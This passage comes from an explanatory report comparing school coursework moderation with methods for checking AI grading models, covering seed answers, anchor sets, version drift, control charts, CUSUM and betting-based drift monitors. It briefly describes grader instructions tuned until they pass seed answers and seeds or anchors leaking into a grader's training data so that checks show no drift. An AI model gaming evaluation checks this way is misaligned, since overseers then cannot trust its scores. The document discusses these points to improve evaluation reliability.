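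OxfordAQA does not use the moderator's mark even for work the moderator has read, because it says it would be unfair to treat students in the sample differently from their classmates. Otherwise a student's mark would depend on whether the board happened to select their work. Cambridge OCR now makes exceptions. If the moderator has seen every candidate's work, the moderator's marks stand. The board also uses the moderator's mark for a single candidate whose original mark is far out of line, or for two candidates in exceptional cases.

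Before OCR's system adjusted marks automatically, the results had to pass six checks:

- In the sample, no moderator's mark was further from the line than 10% of the maximum mark.
- The average squared difference between the moderator's marks and the line was at most 3.5.
- The school and the moderator did not differ greatly on the highest or lowest pieces in the sample.
- More than one mark was out of tolerance.
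- The average adjustment was no larger than 15% of the maximum mark.
- The correlation between the two sets of marks was at least 0.75.

If the results failed any check, staff reviewed the case. They could exclude an unusual candidate and refit the line, or set the adjustments by hand. When no reasonable adjustment exists, the current rules require either the school to re-mark its work with the moderator's guidance or the moderator to mark all of it.

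### Results from June 2012

Gill reports that OCR moderated coursework from 35,011 centres (schools and colleges) in the June 2012 exam season. England has only about 6,000 exam centres, so the figure seems to include a centre once for each piece of coursework it entered.

At 28.0% of these centres, at least one mark in the sample was out of tolerance, and OCR adjusted the marks of 22.5%. At the others, applying the line would not have changed any mark by more than the tolerance. The adjusted centres had 188,091 candidates, of whom 83.4% lost marks, 5.8% gained and 10.8% kept the same mark. The average change was a loss of 3.9 marks, or 6.7% of the maximum.

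Schools that were out of line had therefore mostly been too generous. Gill finds this unsurprising, since teachers want their students to do well. Developers who grade their own models have a similar incentive. The percentages cover only the centres that OCR adjusted, though, and the rest may also have been slightly generous, but within the tolerance.

The centres whose marks were adjusted had nonetheless ranked their students in nearly the same order as the moderators did. The correlation between the two sets of marks was above 0.95 at 81.7% of these centres, above 0.90 at 91.5%, and below 0.75 at only 2.0%. Teachers can evidently rank their own students well without knowing how their school compares with others. The correlations are somewhat inflated, however, because OCR calculated them from samples that deliberately included the highest and lowest marks, and a wide range of marks raises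 a correlation.

The six checks flagged 31.3% of the adjusted centres, and staff changed the adjustment at 14.6% of those. Gill takes the low rate of changes as a sign that the calculation works well. That may be right, but staff saw the proposed adjustment before deciding, so they may have been too ready to accept it.

### What six pieces of work can miss

Whether a first sample of six is enough for a school with 100 candidates depends on the error. If one mark in ten is out of tolerance and the bad marks are scattered at random, the chance that all six marks look acceptable is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, treating the sample as a random draw. The moderator would then approve all the school's marks. A sample of 15 would miss the problem only 21% of the time, but the moderator looks at 15 pieces only if the first six reveal a problem.

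Large, uniform leniency is much harder to miss. If nine marks in ten are out of tolerance, the chance that a sample of six pieces includes none of them is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Even if only half are out of tolerance, the chance is 1.6%.

The sample is therefore good at finding the kind of error that a line can correct. If a school has a few wrong marks, some too high and some too low, no line would have fixed them. Nobody discovers these errors, and the students keep marks that are higher or lower than they should be.

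Problems also arise when one teacher marks differently from the others. If five teachers each mark a fifth of the work and one is lenient, the chance that a random sample of six contains none of that teacher's marking is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If the sample does include some of it, a single adjustment line will also lower the marks of the other four teachers' students. The boards rely on schools to resolve such differences before submitting their marks. Cuff (2018), in *International approaches to the moderation of non-examination assessments in secondary education*, reviewed 23 education systems and found only one, Namibia, whose rules explicitly require a sample from each teacher. The Caribbean Examinations Council and New Zealand instead pick some schools at random for an extra audit, which the Caribbean council's moderators use to check work outside the main sample.

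With a tolerance of two marks, a school that gives everyone two marks too many keeps its marks unchanged, while a school that gives everyone three too many has all three deducted. The second school was only one mark more generous, but its students finish two marks behind equally good students at the first. On a 40-mark piece of coursework, two marks are 5% of the total. Such differences may be acceptable when human judgement is involved, but differences of that size between AI models can change which one leads a ranking.

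### Moderators who can see the marks

Moderators know the school's mark before they decide what mark they would give. For *An exploratory investigation into how moderators of non-examined assessments make their judgements*, Cuff (2017) interviewed ten moderators from four exam boards about work they were moderating at the time. Several started from the school's mark and assumed it was correct unless they found evidence in the work that it was wrong.

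Some moderators went further and changed their own marks. One had given a piece 13 against the teacher's 8, then looked again and moved to a mark within tolerance of the teacher's. Another wanted to cut one student's mark from 35 to 31, which would have put that student below one with 33. To keep the school's order, the moderator gave both 33, while still believing the first student's piece was weaker. A principal moderator said that less experienced colleagues did change marks, but would take off four when ten were needed.

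Seven of the ten moderators arranged the work in the school's order before reading it, which affects how strong the high correlations are as evidence. One moderator had found the order wrong only about twice in ten years. That could mean that schools rarely get it wrong, or that moderators who start from the school's order rarely depart from it.

Ten interviews can't show how much seeing the original marks influences moderators, and Cuff calls for further work to measure this. An earlier study by Crisp, which he cites, found no evidence of bias in moderators' judgements. But he also cites an experiment on politics exams in which two markers agreed more closely when the second knew the first one's marks. A board could measure the effect by having a few moderators mark blind and comparing their adjustments with those of moderators who saw the marks.

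### Disputed adjustments

Schools sometimes object strongly to moderation. Cumiskey, in *History teachers claim A-level coursework grades ‘annihilated’ by moderators*, reports complaints about two boards, AQA and OCR. The head of history at a London school said that all ten of his students had lost between 12 and 15 marks out of 40, although moderators had never marked down his school's history coursework in his 16-year career. A teacher in the East Midlands said that students had lost up to 12 marks, with the highest scorers losing the most. Several teachers said that students had missed university places. Coursework makes up 20% of a history A-level, according to another article in Schools Week, *Ofqual*, so a student who loses 12 marks out of 40 loses 6% of the whole qualification.

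AQA replied that almost three-quarters of schools had needed no change to their marks, a share broadly similar to previous years. OCR said it had found nothing unusual and that the vast majority of changes were minor.

These replies don't settle the matter, because a few schools could have had an unusually severe moderator even if the national figure was normal. The teachers' evidence isn't conclusive either. Cumiskey knew of at least six badly affected schools, but they came to light because their losses were large. A long record of unchanged marks is only partly reassuring if moderators checked as few as six pieces a year and could see the school's marks. And when the line is less steep than one mark for one mark, as in Gill's example, the highest marks naturally lose most. It would help if a second moderator blind-marked a fresh sample from these schools.

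A school that disputes the outcome of moderation can ask for a review. According to Ofqual's *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* (2025), the review uses the same sample of work as the original moderation, so it can correct a moderator's misjudgement but can't show that the sample was unrepresentative. The school pays a fee if the original moderator's marks stand.

Grades can't go down after a review of moderation. This protects students who never asked for a review, since the result applies to the whole school. It also means a review can correct moderation that was too severe but not moderation that was too lenient. If moderators make both errors equally often, correcting only the severe cases leaves the average grade slightly too high.

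In a review of marking, unlike a sample check, a reviewer looks for errors in one student's paper, and the mark can go up or down. A cheaper service only checks that the examiner marked every question and that the marks add up. One qualification may have several papers, each with its own review, so Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) counts reviews separately from the grades that schools challenge. A school that is still unhappy can appeal to the board and finally to a review service that Ofqual runs.

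### External examiners in universities

British universities mark their own students' work, and no national board adjusts the marks. They rely instead on external examiners, who are academics from other universities. The practice goes back to Durham University, founded in 1832, which brought in examiners from Oxford to show that its degrees were of a similar standard.

Today's external examiners typically comment on draft exam papers, read a sample of marked work, attend the meeting that confirms the results, and write an annual report on whether the marking was fair and the standard is comparable with that of other universities they know. They mostly don't mark students' work themselves, and they usually can't change an individual student's mark, although they can object to the marking as a whole.

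External examiners are useful for spotting a confusing exam question or a department that ignores its own rules. They are less convincing as a guarantee of comparable standards, because each examiner has to carry the standard from one university to another in their head. *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (Bloxham, den-Outer and colleagues, 2016) examined what 24 experienced UK assessors in four subjects noticed when they told stronger work from weaker. The assessors differed in which criteria they chose, how they ranked them and how they scored work against them. Two external examiners could therefore approve different standards in good faith. External examiners also usually see the marks before forming an opinion, as school moderators do.

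### Using these methods on AI grading

Seeds are an obvious choice for checking a grading model. Experts mark them once, and a reviewer can then reuse them in every batch with little extra work, whether at a rate of 5% or 50%. A failed seed is also easier to deal with when the marker is a model. When a board stops a human examiner, someone has to go back over that person's work, whereas an evaluator can correct the model's instructions and have it mark the entire log again, as long as someone checks the new marks too.

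Seeds, which are answers that experts have already marked, are a fair test only while the grader marks them the same way as other answers. A human examiner doesn't know which answers are seeds, but a grading model's training data may include published seeds and their marks. Seeds may also look different from live outputs, for instance because an older model wrote them. Even if neither is true, the people who run the grading model may adjust its instructions until it passes the seeds. A reviewer can guard against these problems by keeping the seeds private, replacing them regularly, and comparing the results with a blind re-mark of live outputs. If the grader agrees with the experts on 95% of the seeds but only 85% of a large random sample from the log, the seeds have stopped being a fair test or were too easy from the start.

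An exam board asks schools for a limited sample of work and uses the same sample again if a school complains. In an AI evaluation with complete logs, a reviewer can draw a new sample whenever someone disputes the result, and can include outputs from any task or model. The argument for ignoring the moderator's mark also doesn't apply, because AI outputs have no claim to equal treatment, so a better mark can replace the old one.

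Moderation checks each school separately, and a reviewer should likewise check the grading of each model under test separately, since a grader may favour some models over others. Six outputs per model would be far too few. A sample of six can reveal a school that gets nearly every mark wrong, but detecting a six-point bias in a pass rate took about 210 re-marks in the earlier example.

Some education systems avoid re-marking. Cuff describes statistical moderation, in which a board rescales each school's coursework marks to have the same average and spread as its exam marks. This covers every student and avoids moderator bias, but it works only if the exam and the coursework measure much the same thing. Hong Kong uses the method for most subjects, but not for design and technology. Doing the equivalent in AI, by rescaling each model's writing marks to match its results on a mathematics test,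 would erase any real difference between the two abilities.

The straight-line adjustment is the hardest part to apply to AI grading, because any rising line keeps the outputs in the grader's order. If a grading model gives 8 to a fluent answer that deserves 4, and 6 to a clumsy answer that deserves 9, no such line will put the clumsy answer first. This matters little for OCR because its schools and moderators agree so well on the order. On the Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's audit, however, all 12 grading models would have failed OCR's check for a correlation of at least 0.75. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the human scores were of uncertain quality and OCR's moderators had seen the schools' marks.

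Fitting the line anyway would keep the average mark right but make good and bad outputs look much more alike than they are. The line's slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the reference marks' spread to the grader's. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal spreads, the slope is 0.5, so an output that the grader put 20 marks above the average ends up only 10 above it. When an exam board finds this much disagreement, it has the work marked again.

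## Drift in the grader's standard

Exam boards check their examiners within a single marking season, but an AI evaluation may run for months or years. A grader that matched the reference marks at the start may not match them later. The provider may replace the grading model, someone may edit its instructions, or human markers may slowly become stricter or more lenient. Anyone who compares scores from before and after such a change can mistake it for a change in the AI system being evaluated.

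### Three causes of a falling average

Suppose a company grades its customer-service assistant every week on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average falls from 0.80 to 0.72. The assistant may have become worse, the grader may have become stricter, or the mix of cases may have changed. If simple questions average 0.90 and complaints average 0.50, the overall average falls from 0.80 to 0.72 when complaints rise from 25% to 45% of cases, even if the assistant and the grader stay the same.

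To help tell these causes apart, a reviewer can compare the averages for each type of case and have the current grader re-score old outputs.

| Cause | Average for each type of case | New scores for old outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Worse system | Falls | Unchanged |
| Stricter grader | Falls | Fall |
| More difficult mix of cases | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The first check depends on how well the types describe the cases. If the complaints become harder to answer, their average score falls too, and the assistant looks worse than it is. Two causes can also occur at once.

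Exam researchers use "drift" for a change in the markers' standard, but some AI researchers use it more broadly. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use "judge drift" for any loss of agreement between a grading model and human marks as the stream of cases changes, even if the model stays the same. They had grading models rate 500 turns from online-shopping conversations, and abruptly changed the distribution of human scores after turn 214. In one set-up, before the change, the grader's average error was 58% smaller with instructions tuned on earlier turns than with untuned instructions. Just after the change, with the same model and the same tuned instructions, the error was 12% larger than with the untuned ones. By the end, after more tuning, it was 25% smaller. Most other set-ups also recovered only part of what they had lost, although they received immediate human feedback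 on every turn, which few working systems could provide.

The tuned instructions may have fit the old cases too closely. Only new human marks on current cases can show this, because re-scoring old outputs would have produced the same marks as before. Each round of tuning also changes the grader, so marks from before and after it may not be comparable.

### Re-scoring old exam answers

Long-running educational surveys face the same problem with human markers. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils for decades, and it reuses some questions years later. If the new pupils get higher marks, they may know more or the new markers may be more generous. NAEP therefore requires trend scoring, in which current markers re-score answers from earlier years. Markers must also pass a test on old answers during training, according to NAEP's scoring documentation.

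The federal statistics agency NCES, which runs the survey, reports the results as exact agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation, which all measure how closely two sets of marks match. The two markings can be years apart. *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers reading answers that nine-year-olds wrote in 2012 and markers re-scored in 2020.

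The way a reviewer selects old answers can make the standard seem to have drifted when it hasn't. Suppose 80% of answers deserve a pass, and every marker, old or new, wrongly marks 10% of the answers that deserve a pass and 10% of those that deserve a fail. A reviewer picks 100 answers that the old markers passed and 100 that they failed. The new markers will pass about 88 of the first hundred and 35 of the second. Their pass rate is therefore 61%, against 50% for the old markers, so they look 11 points more lenient even though they apply the same standard. This happens because about 31 of the 100 old fails were mistakes, and the new markers correct most of them.

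Weighting the two groups by their shares of all the old answers, 74% passes and 26% fails, removes the illusion, and both sets of markers then have a pass rate of 74%. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* shows by calculation that exact agreement and the t-statistic, a standard test for a difference in averages, can both mislead in such studies. Weighting gives both the right expected value, but the usual significance levels may still be wrong. The same applies when one scoring program re-scores answers that another has marked. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato compared t-tests with measures that use only the order of the marks. The best versions of each differed by just 1.8%, so the choice of answers probably matters more than the choice of test.

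Drift among trained human markers can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research in which essay markers became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed pupils' results by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. However, Measurement Inc. is a scoring company, and one well-run programme does not prove that all markers are this stable.

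### Three ways in which a new version can differ

A provider can replace a grading model overnight. In Sunkavalli's audit, having the old and new versions mark the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes. A new version can shift the average score, but it can also change the grading in other ways.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a grading model's mark with the formula

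mark = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the model's assessment of one quality of the output, such as soundness or novelty, and each w is the weight of that quality. The number b raises or lowers the total for every output, and g is a rising function that turns the total into a mark. A new version can change b, the weights or g. Zhang and Yang call these changes of origin, order and resolution. An invented example with four outputs shows the difference:

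| | A | B | C | D | Mean | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | |
| New version, change of origin | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7 | Calibrate |
| New version, change of order | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | Rescore |
| New version, loss of resolution | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Withhold |

Someone who monitored only the mean would notice the change of origin, which is the easiest to repair, and miss the other two.

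After a change of origin, a reviewer can convert old marks into new ones by adding a constant or fitting a rising curve, but no conversion can correct a change of order. Suppose the old version of the grader gives soundness and novelty equal weight, and the new version weights them 80% and 20%. One proposal has 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another has 4 and 8. The old version gives both a 6, while the new version gives the first 7.2 and the second 4.8. A reviewer can't tell from two identical old marks which should rise and which should fall, so the new version has to mark both proposals again. Marking again doesn't help if the version doing it has lost resolution, because it gives good and bad work the same mark.

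### What three upgrades changed

Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades of openly available models using 348 research proposals derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences, each with human reviewers' scores. Of these, 48 were anchors: 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 formed a pool that represented normal work. Because the proposals and instructions stayed fixed, any change in the marks beyond random variation came from the model.

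The shifts in the table are in units of the marks' standard deviation (SD). Turnover is the share of proposals in the old version's top 30% that were not in the new version's top 30%. The pool figures cover 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and all 300 for Mistral.

| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Turnover in top 30% | Pairs with tied marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
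| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Qwen's standard mainly shifted by a constant amount. The new version was more lenient than the old one by nearly the same amount on the anchors and on the pool, and it was better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones.

Gemma's marks shifted little on average across the pool, but the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they had rated highest. The best straight-line conversion from old marks to new ones removed less than 8% of the variation in the gaps between them. The two versions therefore mostly disagreed about particular proposals, rather than differing only in how widely they spread their marks, which a straight-line conversion could correct. The new version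 may well be the better grader, since its marks had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' scores for soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. An upgrade can thus improve the grading and still make new scores incomparable with old ones.

Mistral's new version distinguished between proposals much less than the old one did. It gave 93% of the 300 proposals the same mark, and only about 21 received a different one. Anyone using these marks to select the best 90 would have to fill at least 69 of the places with a tie-breaking rule. The 59% turnover in the top 90 between versions is not far from the 70% that random selection would produce on average.

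Some of the turnover is noise, though. When the old Mistral version graded the pool a second time, 38% of its top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang estimate that, beyond the turnover expected from repetition alone, the upgrades added 14 percentage points for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

Mistral's failure would be easy to overlook because the new version still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. When it only had to list defects, its counts separated flawed proposals from sound ones better than the old version's. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning raised the spread of its marks on the anchors from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the old version's 0.94. On a set of code reviews, the new version marked 1.8 points higher than the old one on average but used the scale normally. Checking a version on one kind of task, with one set of instructions, therefore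 doesn't show that it will grade reliably on other tasks or with other instructions.

A newer model might also grade differently because it knows more about the subject. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. The gap between the versions shrank by only 0.06 SD, and irrelevant facts had at least as large an effect. But the facts about the proposals covered few of their known weaknesses, so expert notes on those weaknesses might still narrow the gap.

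The direction of a shift is hard to predict. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the same anchors, while DeepSeek's larger V4 model was 0.42 SD more lenient than the smaller one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also finds that upgrading the grading model has no uniform effect. It compared neighbouring models in two families by their accuracy, meaning how often they agreed with the benchmark's labels when choosing between two answers. Moving from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model to the 4-billion one raised accuracy from 0.463 to 0.617 on one dataset, but none of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a reliable change. The MiniMax releases may still not be interchangeable, because two versions can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes.

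### An audit before the new version takes over

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 grading calls on the anchors, before the new version marks anything that matters. The reviewer works through three checks in order:

1. If the new version gives more than half of the anchors the same mark, or separates sound from flawed anchors by less than 0.30 SD, it has lost resolution. The evaluator should not use it.
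2. If the two versions rank the anchors less alike than each version does when it repeats its own marking, the order has changed. The evaluator should either have the new version rescore all the outputs or keep the old version.
3. If the two versions put more than 10% of the anchors on different sides of the pass mark, but the order is intact, the origin has moved. The evaluator can calibrate the marks with the anchors.

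Repeating the marking matters in the second check because a noisy grader can give the same answer different scores. Without the repeats, a reviewer might blame the new version for scoring differences that the old one would also have produced.

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing results from the three upgrades, then applied them unchanged to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. The audit recommended calibration for both pairs. They tested this advice on 220 proposals for the GPT pair. The two versions made different pass-or-fail decisions on 33% of the proposals before calibration and 19% after.

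Under a strict reading of the second check, the recommendation would have been to rescore instead. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.66 between the two GPT versions on those proposals, but 0.82 between two rounds of marking by GPT-5.5. The pattern was the same for Qwen, with 0.61 between versions and about 0.7 within each. Zhang and Yang nevertheless treat both cases as changes of origin. Calibration may be enough for an average or a pass rate, but anyone who needs to rank particular outputs should have the new version rescore them.

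### Control charts and CUSUM

An audit at each upgrade helps only if the evaluator knows about the upgrade. A provider may change a model without announcing it, so some evaluators also re-score anchors continuously.

Factories have long used control charts for a similar purpose. Suppose a grader re-scores 25 anchors every week, and a reviewer records the average gap between its marks and the reference marks. While the grader is stable, this weekly average varies around its baseline with a standard deviation of 0.05. The reviewer draws limits three standard deviations, or 0.15, above and below the baseline, and investigates when a week's result falls outside them. If the results follow a normal distribution, a stable grader will fall outside the limits by chance in 0.27% of weeks, or about one week in 370.

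Control charts of this kind detect large shifts well but are slow to detect small ones. If the grader becomes 0.05 more lenient, a week's result has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the upper limit, so an alarm takes about 44 weeks on average. Each week is tested separately, so a long run of slightly high results does not trigger an alarm.

A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up such results. After each week, the reviewer calculates

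new sum = max(0, old sum + d − 0.5)

where d is the number of standard deviations by which the week's result exceeds the baseline. Results of 1.2, 0.3 and 1.6 produce sums of 0.7, 0.5 and 1.6. Subtracting 0.5 each week keeps the sum near zero while the grader is stable, and the reviewer investigates when it passes 5. A lasting shift of one standard deviation adds half a point a week on average, so an alarm takes about 10 weeks instead of 44. A second sum does the same for strictness. With both, false alarms occur about once in 465 weeks.

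### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Any method with a fixed chance of a false alarm at each check will eventually raise one. Even at 0.27% a week, the control chart has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm within seven years. A conventional test at the 5% level does much worse when repeated, because the 5% applies to a single test. Twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

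Li measured the effect on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, with one anchor re-scored after every fifth output. A rolling z-test, which Li calls the default practice in industry, compared the latest batch of gaps with the baseline at the 5% level after each new anchor. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In 16 of the 60 streams in which the grader did change, it raised an alarm before the change. People who use the test will often investigate a grader that hasn't changed, and may learn to ignore the alarms.

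Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but small changes harder to detect. Li tried this with Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, using 60 drift-free streams to set the threshold. False alarms fell to 8%, but Page–Hinkley detected a real version change in only 8% of streams. It detected larger changes more often, catching a stricter prompt in 65% of streams and an artificial shift of 0.25 in 100%.

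### Betting against an unchanged grader

Li's alternative is anytime-valid, meaning its limit on false alarms holds however often someone checks the results and whenever they stop. It measures the evidence that the grader has changed as the winnings of a hypothetical gambler who bets that it has.

The anchors are outputs with frozen human marks. At regular intervals, the current grader re-scores one of them at random. If y is the grader's new score and h is the human mark, both from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap is

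x = (y − h + 1)/2

The value x is 0.5 when the grader's score equals the human mark, and higher when the grader is more generous. Before monitoring begins, the original grader scores every anchor, and the average of x becomes the baseline q. Only a departure from q counts as drift, so the grader doesn't have to agree with the human marks. If it was always slightly strict, q is below 0.5.

The gambler starts with 1 and bets an amount λ that the grader has become more lenient. After each re-scoring, the evidence grows or shrinks:

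new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ(x − q))

A second gambler bets on strictness, using q − x in place of x − q. Before each new score, each gambler chooses λ using only the earlier scores and keeps the bet small enough that the evidence cannot become negative.

If the grader is unchanged, x equals q on average, so the bets are fair and neither gambler can expect to gain. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 40 would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. This limit holds however many bets are made, so a reviewer can check the results after every re-scoring without raising the chance of a false alarm.

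With several criteria on the rubric there are two gamblers for each, and the alarm threshold is

threshold = 2R/α

where R is the number of criteria and α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For one criterion and a 5% chance, this is 2/0.05 = 40.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5, the bet is 1, and the grader becomes 0.2 more lenient on every anchor. The rescaled gap then rises by 0.1, so each re-scoring multiplies the evidence by 1.1. After 38 re-scorings the evidence is 37.4, and the 39th takes it to 41.1, past the threshold. With one re-scoring after every fifth output, the alarm comes about 195 outputs after the change.

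Random variation delays the alarm. If the grader is 0.6 more generous on half of the anchors and 0.2 stricter on the other half, the average shift is still 0.2, but the evidence grows by a factor of 1.3 half of the time and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 the other half. One step of each kind multiplies the evidence by 1.17, compared with 1.21 for two steps at a constant shift of 0.2, and the alarm takes about 47 re-scorings.

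### Deciding between the system and the grader

Anchors reveal changes only in the grader, since changes in the system can't alter old outputs. Li combines them with a system monitor, the topic-by-topic check of new outputs described earlier. The monitor relies on a stronger grading model to score a sample of those outputs, and the anchors are used to check that model for changes.

When the stronger model becomes stricter, the scores for new outputs fall, so the system monitor may raise an alarm even though the system is as good as before. Because this false alarm may come before the anchor alarm, Li waits for a fixed number of outputs, called the guard window, before blaming the system. Li concludes that the grader changed if the anchor alarm comes before the system alarm or within the window after it, and that the system changed otherwise. For example, if the window is 300 outputs and the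 system alarm comes at output 700, an anchor alarm at output 900 means that the grader changed, but one at output 1,050 is too late to count.

Li tested the method on responses from AI assistants, with 200 anchors, a re-scoring after every fifth output and a change at output 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced the original grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scored up to 0.07 higher on average, depending on the criterion. The anchors detected this in all 60 runs, but typically took 498 outputs to do so. In a comparison that apparently excludes alarms from before the change, the figure is 58 of 60. With 50 anchors and a re-scoring after every 20th output, detection fell to 7%.

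The monitor never falsely flagged the system because of this version change, but that is weak evidence that the guard window works. The new version was more lenient, and the system monitor reacts only to falling scores.

A stricter prompt was the harder test because it lowered most of the scores. With a guard window of 300, Li's method identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly identified the system in the other ten. A window of 50 would have produced 29 wrong verdicts. The main drawback of a longer window is that it delays a verdict against the system.

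In half of the 120 runs, the system had also become worse. Li still counts "the grader changed" as the correct verdict in those runs, reasoning that nobody can trust the system alarm until someone has recalibrated the grader. This is reasonable, but a company that stopped investigating after that verdict would miss a real decline. A reviewer should have a grader of known standard regrade the recent outputs.

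The results partly carried over to a second dataset made up of summaries. The method detected the version change in 50 of 60 runs and correctly attributed all 120 strict-prompt cases, because the stricter prompt lowered scores more on summaries. Evidence from the anchors has to accumulate faster than evidence from the system monitor. When Li re-scored too few anchors on the first dataset, the method attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the grader had changed. The full arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the stronger model score every output.

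### Anchors that mislead

A reviewer can generalize from anchors to normal work only if the grader treats the two alike. In Zhang and Yang's tests, Gemma's shift was almost three times as large on the anchors as on the pool. For the GPT pair, the shift was smaller on the anchors (0.45 SD) than on the pool (0.73 SD). The two GPT versions reached different pass/fail decisions on 12.5% of the anchors but 33% of the pool, so a reviewer who relied on the anchors would have underestimated how many decisions changed.

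Calibration can make matters worse if the anchors are badly chosen. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line to 24 anchors and applied it to other proposals. For Gemma, this widened the average gap from 0.06 to 0.74 SD. The old version had given all of these anchors marks between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine the slope. Random samples from the pool worked better for Qwen, with 40 proposals typically removing 76% of the average gap. For Gemma, even 80 proposals typically removed only 25%, as one would expect after a change of order.

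Random anchors are less suited, however, to checking whether the grader still separates good work from bad, because that requires enough of each. When Zhang and Yang drew sets of eight anchors without balancing them, 62% of the sets could not support this check at all. About 24 balanced anchors were enough for graders that worked normally. It therefore makes sense to keep a balanced set for this check and a random set for measuring the shift.

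Li uses a single set of anchors for all topics, which weakens the test when the grader changes on only one topic. In the earlier example, suppose the grader becomes 0.2 more lenient on a tenth of the anchors and stays the same on the rest. The average shift is 0.02, and each re-scoring multiplies the evidence by about 1.01. An alarm then takes around 370 re-scorings instead of 39, and random variation would delay it further. Separate anchor sets for each topic would detect the change sooner, but they need more human marks and a higher alarm threshold.

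Anchors, like seeds, can leak into a grading model's training data. The model could then reproduce the frozen marks while its standard shifted on everything else, and the anchors would show no drift. Zhang and Yang describe contamination of graders' training data as a worry that nobody had measured.

They also asked each model to name the proposals it was marking and checked the titles. The new Qwen version recognised 29% of them and the old version 12%. The gap between the two versions was 0.155 SD larger on the recognised proposals than on the others. This doesn't prove that recognition changed the marks, because the recognised proposals were also older and better, and a test with disguised titles was inconclusive. Recognition also can't explain most of Qwen's shift, because the new version was still 0.29 SD more lenient on proposals from 2026, which are too recent to be in the models'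 training data. Asking a model whether it recognises an anchor isn't enough, since Gemma 3 claimed to recognise proposals that it couldn't correctly name 36% of the time.

Keeping the anchors private and replacing them regularly helps, as it does for seeds, but a grader on a provider's servers still receives the anchors' text at every re-scoring. The same version of the grader should score both the old and new anchors, because otherwise the replacement may look like drift.

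Anchors also become outdated when the standard changes. If a company decides that its assistant should no longer apologise at length, the old human marks will favour answers the company no longer wants. A grader that follows the new policy will then differ from the frozen marks and set off the anchor alarm, even though the grader is not at fault. Li recommends having people periodically re-mark the anchors under the current standard.

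### A weekly human check

Frozen anchors can't reveal a change in the mix of cases, so some evaluators also have people mark a fresh sample. Kong and colleagues did this every week for Netflix's recommendation explanations. They sampled about 300 explanations, with fixed proportions that the grader had passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, so that the weeks were comparable. They favoured new titles, where they expected problems to appear first. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority label served as the reference mark.

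Kong and colleagues then compared the grader and each rater with the majority. They raised an alert if the grader's result on any measure, such as the share of bad explanations it rejected, was below

average of the raters' results − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' results

If three raters reject 86%, 90% and 94% of the bad explanations, the average is 90%, the standard deviation is 4 points, and the limit is 82%. In a week with harder explanations, the raters might reject only 70%, 80% and 90%, and the limit would fall to 60%, so the grader doesn't fail just because the explanations are hard to judge.

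The limit would also fall if the raters became careless, so poor human marking can hide a poor grader. A standard deviation from three raters is also very uncertain. On the other hand, each rater's label counts towards the majority and the grader's doesn't, which makes the raters look slightly better by comparison and the test a little stricter. Because the rule is applied to each week separately, a slow decline could continue for months before any week's result fell below the limit. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) of the weekly results would help detect such a decline.

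In a five-week trial with tens of millions of viewers, the grader stayed within the limit on every measure every week. Kong and colleagues therefore never had to retune it, and it is unknown how well the alert works on a real change.

The human readers found problems that the agreement figures did not show. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared labels but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every criterion but still read oddly. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the grader follow. The raters and the grader can still agree perfectly after a revision, even though some explanations that passed before it would now fail. To compare pass rates from before and after the revision, the evaluator has to regrade a sample of the older explanations under the new guidelines.

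## Errors in tasks, answer keys and scoring rules

A grader that follows its instructions correctly can still give wrong marks if the instructions are wrong. One SWE-bench Verified task asks for a change to a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", but that name doesn't appear in the task description. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails, and rerunning the tests gives the same result.

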